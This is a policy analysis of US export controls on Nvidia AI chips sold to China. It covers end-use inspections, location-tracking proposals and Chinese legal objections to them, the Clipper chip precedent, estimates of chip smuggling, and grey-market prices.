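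BIS also added 31 Chinese companies to the Unverified List on 7 October 2022, the day it announced the policy. For companies already on the list, the second period began immediately and ended on 6 December. That day, Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said the ministry had become more forthcoming, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China*. But he said it was "not the first time we've seen such a change of attitude" and that success would depend on how long it lasted.

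The improvement lasted at least a year. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the 12 months after the announcement, according to Kurland's testimony, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*. That was a little under a tenth of the roughly 1,500 checks BIS completed worldwide in 2023.

This is good evidence that the ministry could arrange visits once refusal threatened Chinese companies' supplies. China's Covid restrictions complicate the comparison, because they covered most of the period without checks and made every kind of visit harder. But China lifted most of them only after Estevez had spoken, so lifting them can't explain the first change of attitude, though it probably made it easier to reach 130.

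The number of visits is weaker evidence about diversion. Neither official gave the results, and Kurland's figure does not show who chose the sites, how much warning the companies had or how freely the officers could look around. The episode also did not test access to AI chips on any scale, because BIS was then refusing licences for the most advanced ones. Asking to see a few machine tools is a smaller request than asking to inspect the data centre where a leading company trains its models.

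### The record up to 2026

According to the inspector general's June 2026 audit, BIS selected 84 shipments for post-shipment verification visits in China and Hong Kong combined in fiscal year 2020, 84 in 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. Fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022, so the jump to 238 coincides almost exactly with the first year of the new policy.

These figures count selections rather than completed visits, which may explain an apparent conflict with Kurland's testimony. BIS selected 146 shipments in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, when China was allowing no checks. If both sources are right, then the shipments went to Hong Kong, BIS closed the cases as unverified, or officers made the visits later.

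The 642 selections over five years came from more than 9.3 million exports, or about one in 14,600. Most of those exports were ordinary goods that nobody would want to inspect, so coverage of sensitive ones was presumably better. When the auditors looked, BIS still had 99 of the 642 cases open. In 23, involving goods worth $1.75 million, no visit had taken place. Most of the other 76 did involve a visit, but analysts had not closed them on time, and half had been open for more than a year. Because of these delays, 13 cases with bad results did not lead to the watch-list entries they should have, and BIS had not opened preliminary investigations in five.

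BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but objected to the overall finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its work. The objection is reasonable, but the backlog still means that Chinese consent is not the only constraint, because a visit that the ministry allows is of little use if US officials don't act on the result.

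A lack of staff adds to the problem. BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places, including China and Hong Kong, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024). About a quarter of its checks worldwide ended with an unfavourable or unverified rating. That is not an estimate of the share of all exports that are diverted, because BIS chooses to visit suspicious buyers.

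The audit's figures end in September 2024, more than a year before Washington agreed to license H200s for China, so they can't show whether the ministry would let officers see those chips. The threat behind the 2022 policy remains official, at least in general terms, as the International Trade Administration's guide still warns that a company may end up on either list if BIS is "prevented from accomplishing" a check. Some members of Congress doubt the value of such visits. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baird, 2026), proposed in June, would have the State Department review how reliable end-use checks on Chinese companies are.

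### Whether the threat works on firms told to buy domestic chips

The 2022 policy depends on how much a company would lose by being put on the Entity List, and Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips reduces that loss. The largest internet companies would still lose a considerable amount. Even if Tencent moved half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, it would have at least 15 billion yuan of purchases at risk, besides any American software and other equipment it uses. ByteDance and Alibaba are in a similar position. All three would probably rather accept an inspection than be put on the Entity List.

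The threat is weaker against a state-funded data centre that is allowed to install only domestic AI chips. It may still need American software or networking equipment, but it has already had to plan to operate without Nvidia chips. The threat is weaker still against Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2019.

The company's preference also doesn't determine whether an inspection happens, because the ministry gives the consent. In 2022 the ministry had to weigh its objection to foreign inspectors against the damage to Chinese companies that depended on American suppliers. By 2026 another part of the Chinese government was keeping hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s out of the mainland. Officials who want companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips might see some advantage in a listing that forced companies to do so. The threat of a listing is also less believable when BIS would be cutting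 off customers to whom Washington had just decided to allow sales.

Some companies may themselves want the ministry to refuse an inspection. If a company has quietly imported more of its licensed H200s than Beijing approved, an American officer working alone might find nothing wrong. If a ministry official comes along, as the 1998 understanding provided, the Chinese government also learns about the extra chips. The company must then choose between a possible American listing and exposure at home.

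The threat therefore probably still works in late 2026 on companies that have large American orders and nothing to hide from the Chinese government, which are also the companies least likely to have diverted chips.

### What a random sample can find

With full access, inspectors would need to check surprisingly few chips. Let *f* be the fraction of chips that are missing and *n* the number that inspectors look for, chosen at random from a list of serial numbers. Each choice has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is where it should be. The probability that all *n* are in place is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability of finding at least one gap is

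1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing and inspectors look for 60 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 per cent. The chance is about the same whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

Small gaps are harder to find. If only 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 60 checks have about a 45 per cent chance of finding a gap, and inspectors would need 299 checks to reach 95 per cent. One per cent of 100,000 chips is still 1,000 chips, enough to be worth smuggling. If 5 per cent of the computers had gone missing, a single random check, like the one supercomputer visit in China, would have had a 5 per cent chance of finding a problem.

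### When the host picks the site or gives warning

The formula works only if inspectors can choose freely what to check, and the Chinese terms restrict that choice. For example, if a company has ten data centres of 1,000 chips each and has secretly sold 500 chips from one of them, 5 per cent of its chips are missing. Sixty checks spread at random over all ten sites would find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time.

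Now suppose the officer can visit only one site. Half the chips are missing at one of the ten sites, so 60 checks there would almost certainly find a gap. But if the officer picks a site at random, the chance of visiting that one is only 10 per cent. If the host picks, it can choose one of the nine sites where nothing is missing, and the officer would find no gap even by checking every chip there.

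Advance notice has a similar effect. If the company can retrieve 400 of the 500 missing chips before the visit, only 1 per cent of the fleet is still missing, and even a random sample of 60 would include a missing chip just 45 per cent of the time. Chips that are elsewhere in China could be back within days. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald propose short-notice return requests that would give owners 24 to 48 hours. But the 2022 policy gives the host government 60 days to arrange a visit before a company faces even the milder listing. A ministry could therefore agree to every request but take seven weeks to arrange each visit, without triggering a penalty.

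A company that cannot get the chips back can try to fake them. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server builder Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, so the conspirators allegedly set up non-working replicas for inspectors to see, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations, but the method they describe would defeat any inspector who only compared stickers with a list.

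Replicas lower the chance of success because an inspector may check one without realising that it has replaced a missing chip. If the inspector recognises a replica with probability *d*, the chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 5 per cent of the chips replaced and one replica in five recognised, 60 checks succeed about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent without replicas. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the inspector's chance of recognising each replica is independent of the others. An inspector who can't tell the first replica from a real server will probably not recognise the tenth either. If one inspector in five can spot the replicas and the other four never do, the chance of success falls to about 19 per cent.

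Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone accompanying them against names submitted in advance, test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. In China, an officer would need the host's cooperation for nearly all of this, including permission to open a server, switch it on and, where Chinese data laws allow, take the results away.

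## Security reviews and objections to tracking features

Timed location checks don't require sending an inspector into China, but a chip there has to respond to a server that an outsider trusts. Chinese regulators objected to such checks in July 2025, before any US law required them and before Nvidia had announced any tracking software. If the exporting state requires a tracking feature, the importing government can use that feature as its reason for keeping the chip out.

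### The H20 summons

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over its H20 chip, only weeks after Washington had lifted its restriction on the chip. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. It told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and hand over relevant documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security.

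The CAC based its suspicion on American sources. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC noted that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It did not describe any specific flaw in the H20. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, considers the American tracking plans the CAC's key reason for stepping in. These plans included the Chip Security Act and the White House's AI Action Plan, which had been released the week before and recommended exploring location verification.

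Nvidia replied the same evening, in an email to a Chinese newspaper, that its chips had no backdoors and no way for anyone to access or control them remotely. It made a longer case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed at Washington at least as much as at China. There it compared a chip with a kill switch, which lets someone disable a device remotely, to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. But it defended monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

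Fleet Intelligence fitted that description while it was optional, but it fits less well now that neoclouds outside the United States have to give up their supplier to refuse it.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan. The bigger threat was a cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and private companies became wary of Micron. The CAC does not appear to have opened a cybersecurity review of Nvidia or published any conclusion about the H20.

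### Restrictions after the summons

More restrictions followed without a public finding. Within two weeks, news emerged of official guidance against buying the H20. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Nvidia and AMD had to reassure Beijing that their best chips posed no security risk. In September 2025 the CAC barred companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, according to a Financial Times report cited in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)*. The regulatory news service MLex later described a customs notice banning H200 imports and a separate ban on a range of foreign cybersecurity software. If officials applied the same reasoning to tracking software, they could ban it even if they allowed the chip to be imported.

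Suspicion of the H20 extended to the H200. Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar at a Beijing university, told China Daily in December 2025 that concerns about the H20 were "not baseless" and that some risks remained. In May 2026, TrendForce (2026) relayed a Reuters report of growing pressure within Beijing to block H200 purchases or review them more strictly.

China also adopted a broader standard in April 2026 through Decree 834, the State Council's regulations on supply chains. Article 12, as translated in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, requires companies and research institutions to ensure that their core technologies and related systems are "safe and controllable". The decree does not mention location checks or set a technical test, but a regulator could argue that a chip that reports to a foreign server is not fully under its owner's control.

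It is hard to tell how much of Beijing's objection was about tracking, because it also wanted to protect its own chipmakers. The security concerns also did not stop ByteDance and Tencent from receiving about 10,000 H200s each in August 2026. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that Chinese regulators no longer consider American chip companies reliable business partners, a complaint that goes beyond tracking. Dropping the tracking requirement would therefore probably not reopen the Chinese market. But the H20 case shows that a bill in Congress can be enough to justify a security inquiry into a chip that has no tracking feature.

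### Refusing a chip, disconnecting it or asking for another version

If Beijing blocks a chip because of its tracking feature, BIS still has the licence application and the exporter's records, but it has no chip in China to check. The company that wanted the chip may buy from Huawei or on the grey market instead, and either purchase would lower the share of AI chips in China that are tracked.

Beijing could also admit the chip but block its replies to the tracking server, and might not need a new law to do so. Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law, as Geopolitechs quoted it in 2025, allowed officials who found a significant security risk to summon a network's operator and require it to take measures. Those measures could include blocking the server's address. BIS would still have the export records, the serial numbers and any replies from before the block, but it would need an inspection or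 other evidence to learn where the chip was afterwards.

A demand for a version without the feature would leave more room for compromise, because the Chip Security Act does not require pings. Besides audits, the House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft allows periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States, or by its subsidiaries. The certifying company must have continuous, secure control of the chips. Microsoft could certify the chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but ByteDance could not do the same in Beijing. Unless Commerce approved some other method, verifying a ping-free chip sold to ByteDance would depend on audits, for which American officials need Chinese consent.

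An inspector inside the building could still verify such a chip's identity without any signal leaving the country. The Chinese government might find that easier to accept than regular messages to a foreign server, although it would have to admit the inspector.

### A silent chip and a diverted chip

Chips that are not reporting to a tracking system have not necessarily been diverted. Some are in storage, under repair or deliberately offline, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. An official order to disconnect chips would make a failure to report much weaker evidence of diversion than it already is.

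Let *p* be the share of licensed chips that somebody has diverted, and *s* the share of the remaining chips that are silent for other reasons. If every diverted chip is silent, the probability that a silent chip is a diverted one is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

Suppose 200 of 10,000 licensed chips have been diverted, so *p* is 2 per cent. If 5 per cent of the other 9,800 are switched off or under repair, 490 chips are silent for innocent reasons. Of the 690 silent chips in total, 29 per cent are diverted. Investigators who followed up on silent chips would find a diverted one in fewer than four attempts on average.

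If a Chinese order then disconnects half of the 9,800 chips, the number of silent chips rises to about 5,300 (the 4,900 disconnected chips, 5 per cent of the other 4,900, and the 200 diverted chips, whose number does not change). The probability that a silent chip was diverted falls to 4 per cent. If the order disconnects all 9,800, the probability falls to 2 per cent, the same as for a chip picked at random, so silence no longer helps identify diverted chips.

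The pattern of silence may help BIS distinguish diversion from other causes. If chips at twenty companies stop replying on the same day, the most likely causes are an official order or a network fault. If 500 chips from one reseller stop replying while others in the same building continue, diversion is more plausible. A later reply from another country would be much stronger evidence of diversion. But a general order to disconnect would make smuggling harder to detect, because BIS could not tell chips that smugglers moved afterwards from those that stayed.

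The July 2025 draft counts "efforts to disable" location checks as tampering that exporters must report. If Chinese data centres blocked the checks on official instructions, Nvidia might have to report thousands of chips to BIS even though they had not moved.

### Chinese laws on giving data to foreign authorities

The most direct restriction is Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give "data stored within the territory" to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval, in the translation published by China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The rule also binds multinational companies operating in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Crossborder Transfers of Data* (2021). Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security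 Law* (2021) lists a fine of up to 5 million yuan for breaking it.

Inventory records fit this wording well. A list of serial numbers on a server in Shanghai is stored data, and BIS plausibly counts as a law enforcement body because it investigates violations of export law. A Chinese company that emailed the list to BIS without approval would be taking a serious legal risk. An end-use check is safer if the Ministry of Commerce has agreed to it, but agreement to a visit may not cover every file the officer wants to take.

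Article 36 applies less clearly to pings, because the chip creates its reply on the spot instead of retrieving it from storage, and in most proposals the reply goes to a server run by a company. The article would apply more clearly if BIS ran the server. If Nvidia collected the results and passed them on to BIS, the case would fall somewhere in between. The July 2025 draft would let Commerce require exporters to report chips' locations and users, so Chinese officials could reasonably regard Nvidia as a channel to BIS.

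Article 36 probably does not cover records kept in Hong Kong. In Stanford DigiChina's translation, the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* applies mainly within the "mainland territory". The Chinese term excludes Hong Kong, according to a CSET translator's note on the related Cybersecurity Law. A warehouse there could therefore share a list of the H200s it was storing more freely than a data centre in Shenzhen could after they arrived. However, the law also covers some data handling outside the mainland that harms China's national security or the public interest.

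Article 13 of Decree 834 could affect private auditors because it directs officials to act against anyone who breaks Chinese law while conducting "investigations or information collection activities" on supply chains within China. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, describes this as a ban on unauthorised audits. Gleiss Lutz, a German firm, reads it more narrowly, as making information collection unlawful only if it breaks some other Chinese rule. The narrower reading is closer to the text. Even so, tracing chips from the manufacturer to a data centre is supply-chain research, and an auditor would have to establish that every step was lawful. A signed reply from a chip's owner is harder to describe as an investigation, but a campaign of pings to map the locations of China's chips might count as one.

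The broadest powers come from Decree 835, also issued in April 2026, which lets the Ministry of Justice identify foreign measures as improper uses of jurisdiction over conduct in China. The ministry must consider, among other factors, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. Under Article 6, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), nobody may "implement or assist in implementing" a measure identified this way. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exception.

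This wording could cover both pings and inventory records, because it does not depend on where data is stored or who receives it. If the ministry identified the American tracking requirement as improper, a data centre that left the software running might be assisting with it. Foreign companies that took part could end up on a "Malicious Entity List". Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* lists possible consequences including fines, frozen assets and a ban on bringing products into China. Nvidia would then have to either break US law or risk its remaining Chinese sales.

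The ministry first used the decree in May 2026 and again in August, both times against requests for information. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* explains that both cases concerned European Union investigations into subsidies at Chinese companies, the scanner maker Nuctech and the retailer JD.com. In the JD.com case, the ministry did not dispute the EU's right to investigate. It objected to demands for extensive information about activities inside China, but did not specify which demands went too far. When CMS wrote, the ministry had not issued an order against a particular company under the decree, and nobody was on the new list.

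A request for the serial numbers and users of every chip in a Chinese data centre is much more like those EU requests than a single ping is. But Beijing has a reason not to forbid companies to cooperate with chip tracking. If Washington made tracking a condition of sale, forbidding cooperation would in effect ban the imports, which Beijing can already do by refusing approval.

An older set of blocking rules is less relevant. The Ministry of Commerce's *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021) covers foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries. The ministry used these powers on 2 May 2026 against US sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. A location check on a chip sold by an American company to a Chinese one does not obviously restrict trade with a third country. A US rule that stopped the Chinese owner from reselling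 the chip to a buyer in Pakistan, for example, would be closer to what the blocking rules cover.

### The Clipper chip and trusted platform modules

Nvidia and other opponents of tracking often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed and the government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and data, but the government kept a way to recover the keys. Each encrypted message carried a Law Enforcement Access Field, a block of data that let officials with legal authority identify the chip and decrypt the message. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes encryption backdoors, and political support disappeared.

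In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the backdoor that let users keep the government out. The centre instead describes the flaw as a way for unauthorised people to get in. The receiving chip tested the access field with a checksum only 16 bits long, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then send encrypted messages whose access field was useless to the police. The equivalent for chip tracking would be a false location report, which is a problem for BIS more than for the chip's owner.

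The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* rejects the comparison with Clipper. It argues that Clipper needed special hardware, gave access to the content of messages and relied on a secret algorithm, whereas pings need only a software update, cannot read what a chip is computing and would run under company control. These technical differences are real, but Clipper also showed that buyers can avoid a product over a government feature before anyone abuses it. CSIS recounts that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives to Clipper by appealing to privacy and sovereignty.

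China's treatment of trusted platform modules is a closer precedent for how a receiving government might respond. These small security chips store cryptographic keys and can attest to which software a computer has loaded. China's 1999 regulations on commercial encryption barred the sale of foreign-made encryption products, and manufacturers often shipped computers to China with the module missing or disabled. Chinese developers produced a domestic counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which uses Chinese algorithms. Version 2.0 of the international specification for trusted platform modules later allowed a choice of algorithms, including Chinese ones.

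Beijing thus accepted the function but wanted control over the cryptography. It could do the same with AI chips by letting them prove their identity only with keys that a Chinese authority certified. Those proofs would be useful to Chinese regulators, but BIS could rely on them only if it trusted that authority not to certify a replica or could check independently.

### Tracking and trust in American chips

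Besides Beijing's reaction, critics of the Chip Security Act worry about the security of American and allied systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that these systems use the same chips, so a flaw in the tracking mechanism could expose the location of military or government computers, or let an attacker disable them. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, similarly thinks that features that "call home" could reveal sensitive sites, while smugglers could disable or fool those features.

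Part of this fear came from the original Senate bill, which would have required officials to study ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. The July 2025 House draft appears to delete that study. It also states that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that undermines its cybersecurity. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The draft also says that the Act does not require location hardware.

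The CAIS Action Fund overstates similar language by presenting it as an explicit prohibition. A law that does not direct an official to require kill switches does not forbid them, and other laws might allow them. A foreign buyer also has to consider that a future Congress could change the law. An update might add other functions to software that can only time a reply today, so the owner has to trust whoever writes the updates or be able to inspect and refuse them.

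The supporters have a stronger argument about what a ping reveals. The CAIS Action Fund estimates that a ping would place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km), and notes that Nvidia already offers customers tools that monitor temperature and power use, which can reveal more about their work than a ping would. A circle with a radius of 80 km covers about 20,000 square kilometres, so a single result would not help anyone find a secret building. The estimate is optimistic for places with few landmarks, because the reply would have to arrive within about 0.5 milliseconds if the distance is calculated cautiously, using the speed of light in a vacuum.

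Combined results from many chips are more sensitive than results from a single chip. If 100,000 chips replied, the records would show roughly how much computing power each region had and when an operator expanded. Chinese officials could object to that even if each chip's location was vague. Outsiders would need the same information to estimate China's total computing power, so making the results coarse enough to satisfy Beijing could make them much less useful for anything except catching smugglers.

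Buyers in countries that are not rivals of the United States may share China's distrust. CSIS expects that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe could look for suppliers with fewer American controls, and that firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel might benefit. It compares chips to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying or decided not to buy, partly because of American control over its software. Cost and a desire for strategic autonomy also influenced those decisions, so the example cannot show how many customers a location check alone would drive away.

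Supporters reply that buyers should compare a tracked chip with the chip they could otherwise get. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without tracking, Washington has to restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, and that restrictions also push countries towards Chinese suppliers. The House draft would offer some benefit for accepting tracking, including faster licensing for chips with enhanced security. Under the draft, Commerce would also assess foreign competition every year and, in limited circumstances, could waive the Act's requirements if foreign chips are undermining them.

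For now, the supporters' comparison is more realistic in most markets. Huawei cannot meet demand within China, and since November 2026 most buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore have needed an American licence, so many would probably accept a tracked chip rather than face a long wait or a refusal. The critics' argument will become stronger if Chinese or European suppliers can offer comparable chips in quantity, because a Malaysian data centre could then refuse tracking and still expand. State-funded data centres in China already have to do without Nvidia chips.

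## Smuggling incentives on the buyer's side

A Chinese company that cannot get the Nvidia chips it wants through approved channels may buy them on the grey market. Smugglers supply that market because buyers there pay well above the American price, and Beijing's controls affect the size of that premium. Chinese officials also decide which parts of the trade to punish, and their decisions affect how much outsiders can learn about it.

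### How many chips smugglers take into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In individual chips, the median for 2024 and 2025 together is 466,000, with a range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. That median is consistent with the figure of more than 450,000 that Tavenner cites. The total is higher in H100-equivalents because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are faster than H100s.

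Epoch AI combines two estimates, one from each end of the trade. The first starts with 12 known diversion cases drawn from indictments and news reports. They cover about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro case and that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly nine-tenths of this computing power, and the allegations in both are unproven. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found servers holding only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI assumes that somewhere between none and all of the missing 50,000 went to China.

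A simplified calculation shows how the model estimates total diversion from detected cases. Taking the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two big cases reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000. Multiplying by 0.8, to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, leaves about 153,000. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all diversion, the total is about 610,000. If they have found 80 per cent, it is 190,000, and if 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

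Most of that range therefore comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's median of 25 per cent draws on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But much of the evidence on smuggled chips is in countries where American investigators need permission to look, while a tax authority can demand records from people in its own country. The true rate could easily be lower than 25 per cent.

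The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI took this method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its evidence included online advertisements, which implied that dealers had about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. CNAS calls these figures patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers have a reason to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

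Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024, and that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers of the kind journalists can find. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips. Over both years, this method produces a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

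The published estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents started from CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled the resale half of its estimate on CNAS's work. Some cases also appear in both halves of Epoch AI's estimate.

A scheme that tracked every legal import would cover 25 per cent of China's computing power based on ChinaTalk's figure, or 23 per cent based on Epoch AI's median. At the ends of Epoch AI's range, it would cover 28 or 16 per cent.

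### The risk a smuggler can afford to take

Suppose a smuggler buys a server abroad for *L*, spends *K* on transport and shell companies, and sells it in China for *G*. If somebody intercepts the shipment, the smuggler loses the server and pays a penalty *Z*. With a probability *q* of interception, the average profit is

(1 − *q*)*G* − *L* − *K* − *qZ*

Setting this to zero gives the break-even detection rate:

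*q* = (*G* − *L* − *K*) / (*G* + *Z*)

Smuggling pays on average as long as the real chance of interception is lower than *q*.

At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, according to one person quoted by AsiaOne. Suppose the server costs 2.2 million yuan abroad, handling adds 0.3 million and the penalty for being caught is 3 million. A smuggler would then break even if caught on (6 − 2.2 − 0.3) / (6 + 3), or about 39 per cent, of attempts. At a price of 3 million yuan, the break-even rate would be 0.5 / 6, or about 8 per cent. All figures except the 6 million are illustrative.

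Doubling the price raises the risk a smuggler can accept almost fivefold. With these costs, a tracking scheme that brought the chance of interception to 25 per cent would make smuggling unprofitable at any price below about 4.3 million yuan, but smuggling would still be profitable at 6 million.

The break-even rate also depends heavily on who bears the penalty. Reuters's *Tech war* notes that violating American export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison. If that threat deters a smuggler as much as a loss of 20 million yuan would, the break-even rate at a price of 6 million yuan falls to 13 per cent. A dealer in Shenzhen who faces no penalty at home risks only the server, so *Z* is zero and the rate rises to 58 per cent. A smuggling ring therefore has good reason to give its riskiest jobs to people American prosecutors cannot reach.

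The formula also assumes that the smuggler is caught before being paid. A chip that reveals its location only after a Chinese buyer has installed it exposes the smuggling too late. By then the smuggler in this example has made 3.5 million yuan and risks only the 3 million yuan penalty, so the sale would be profitable even if detection were certain. Location checks would therefore do little to deter the dealer in Shenzhen, though they could still lead investigators to an exporter within American reach, and buyers might pay less for a chip that would expose them.

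For the same reason, *q* is not comparable with Epoch AI's 25 per cent detection rate, which includes shipments that investigators found long after the smugglers had sold the chips.

### Import caps, buying mandates and grey-market prices

An import cap drives some companies that cannot buy the chips they want legally to the grey market, where the extra demand raises the price. A domestic-buying mandate lowers the price if companies accept it, because they stop looking for Nvidia chips. In the example, a cap that pushed the price from 3 million to 6 million yuan would raise the break-even rate from 8 to 39 per cent. A mandate that then brought the price down to 4.5 million would lower the rate to 27 per cent.

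If companies ignore the mandate, the price does not change. If officials then stop the chips at the border, the mandate becomes an import cap and the price rises. An import cap and a mandate that companies accept can both reduce the number of tracked chips, but smuggled chips tend to replace them under a cap, while domestic chips tend to replace them under an accepted mandate.

Reported prices allow a rough test. Most come from traders and other unnamed people who spoke to journalists, and they are often asking prices rather than sale prices. For 2025, the technology sites Notebookcheck and DigiTimes relay Financial Times reporting on servers with B200 chips. Three other reports cover servers with the newer B300, also a Blackwell chip: The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, and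 Ferreira's (2026) *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* reports that in January 2026 resellers valued H200 servers at 50 per cent above the official Chinese list price. Finviz's *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* puts the official price of an eight-chip module at about 1.5 million yuan, which implies a grey-market price of about 2.3 million yuan.

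| Date | Chips in the server | Price in China, million yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Eight B200s | More than 4 | Notebookcheck |
| July 2025 | Eight B200s | 3 to 3.5 | DigiTimes |
| October 2025 | Eight H200s | About 2 (a third of the price a year later) | AsiaOne |
| Late 2025 | Eight B300s | About 4 | The Standard |
| January 2026 | Eight H200s | About 2.3 | Tom's Hardware, Finviz |
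| April 2026 | Eight B300s | About 7 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | Eight B300s | More than 8 | OODA Loop |
| End of October 2026 | Eight H200s | More than 6 | AsiaOne |
| End of October 2026 | Blackwell chips | More than 20 | AsiaOne |
| November 2026 | B300s | Up to about 24 ($3.4 million) | Ferreira |

Buyers' behavior is the best evidence that import caps push them to smugglers. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials were holding H200s at the border, and nobody knew when they would approve the imports. According to Tom's Hardware, companies with an "urgent need" considered the black market instead, and resellers began to receive inquiries. The reverse had happened in July 2025, when resellers reported less trade in B200s after legal sales of the weaker H20 reopened. The US government had caused that earlier shortage, but buyers who need chips have the same reason to look elsewhere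 whichever government blocks the legal supply.

It is hard to say how much of the 2026 price rise came from Beijing's import policy. The price of an H200 server nearly tripled between January and October, while hundreds of thousands of the chips sat in Hong Kong. But over roughly the same period, servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington bans outright, went from about 4 million yuan to more than 20 million. If Beijing's refusal to admit H200s had been the main cause, H200 prices should have risen more than Blackwell prices. Some buyers who could not get H200s may have bid for Blackwells instead, but that probably does not explain a fivefold increase.

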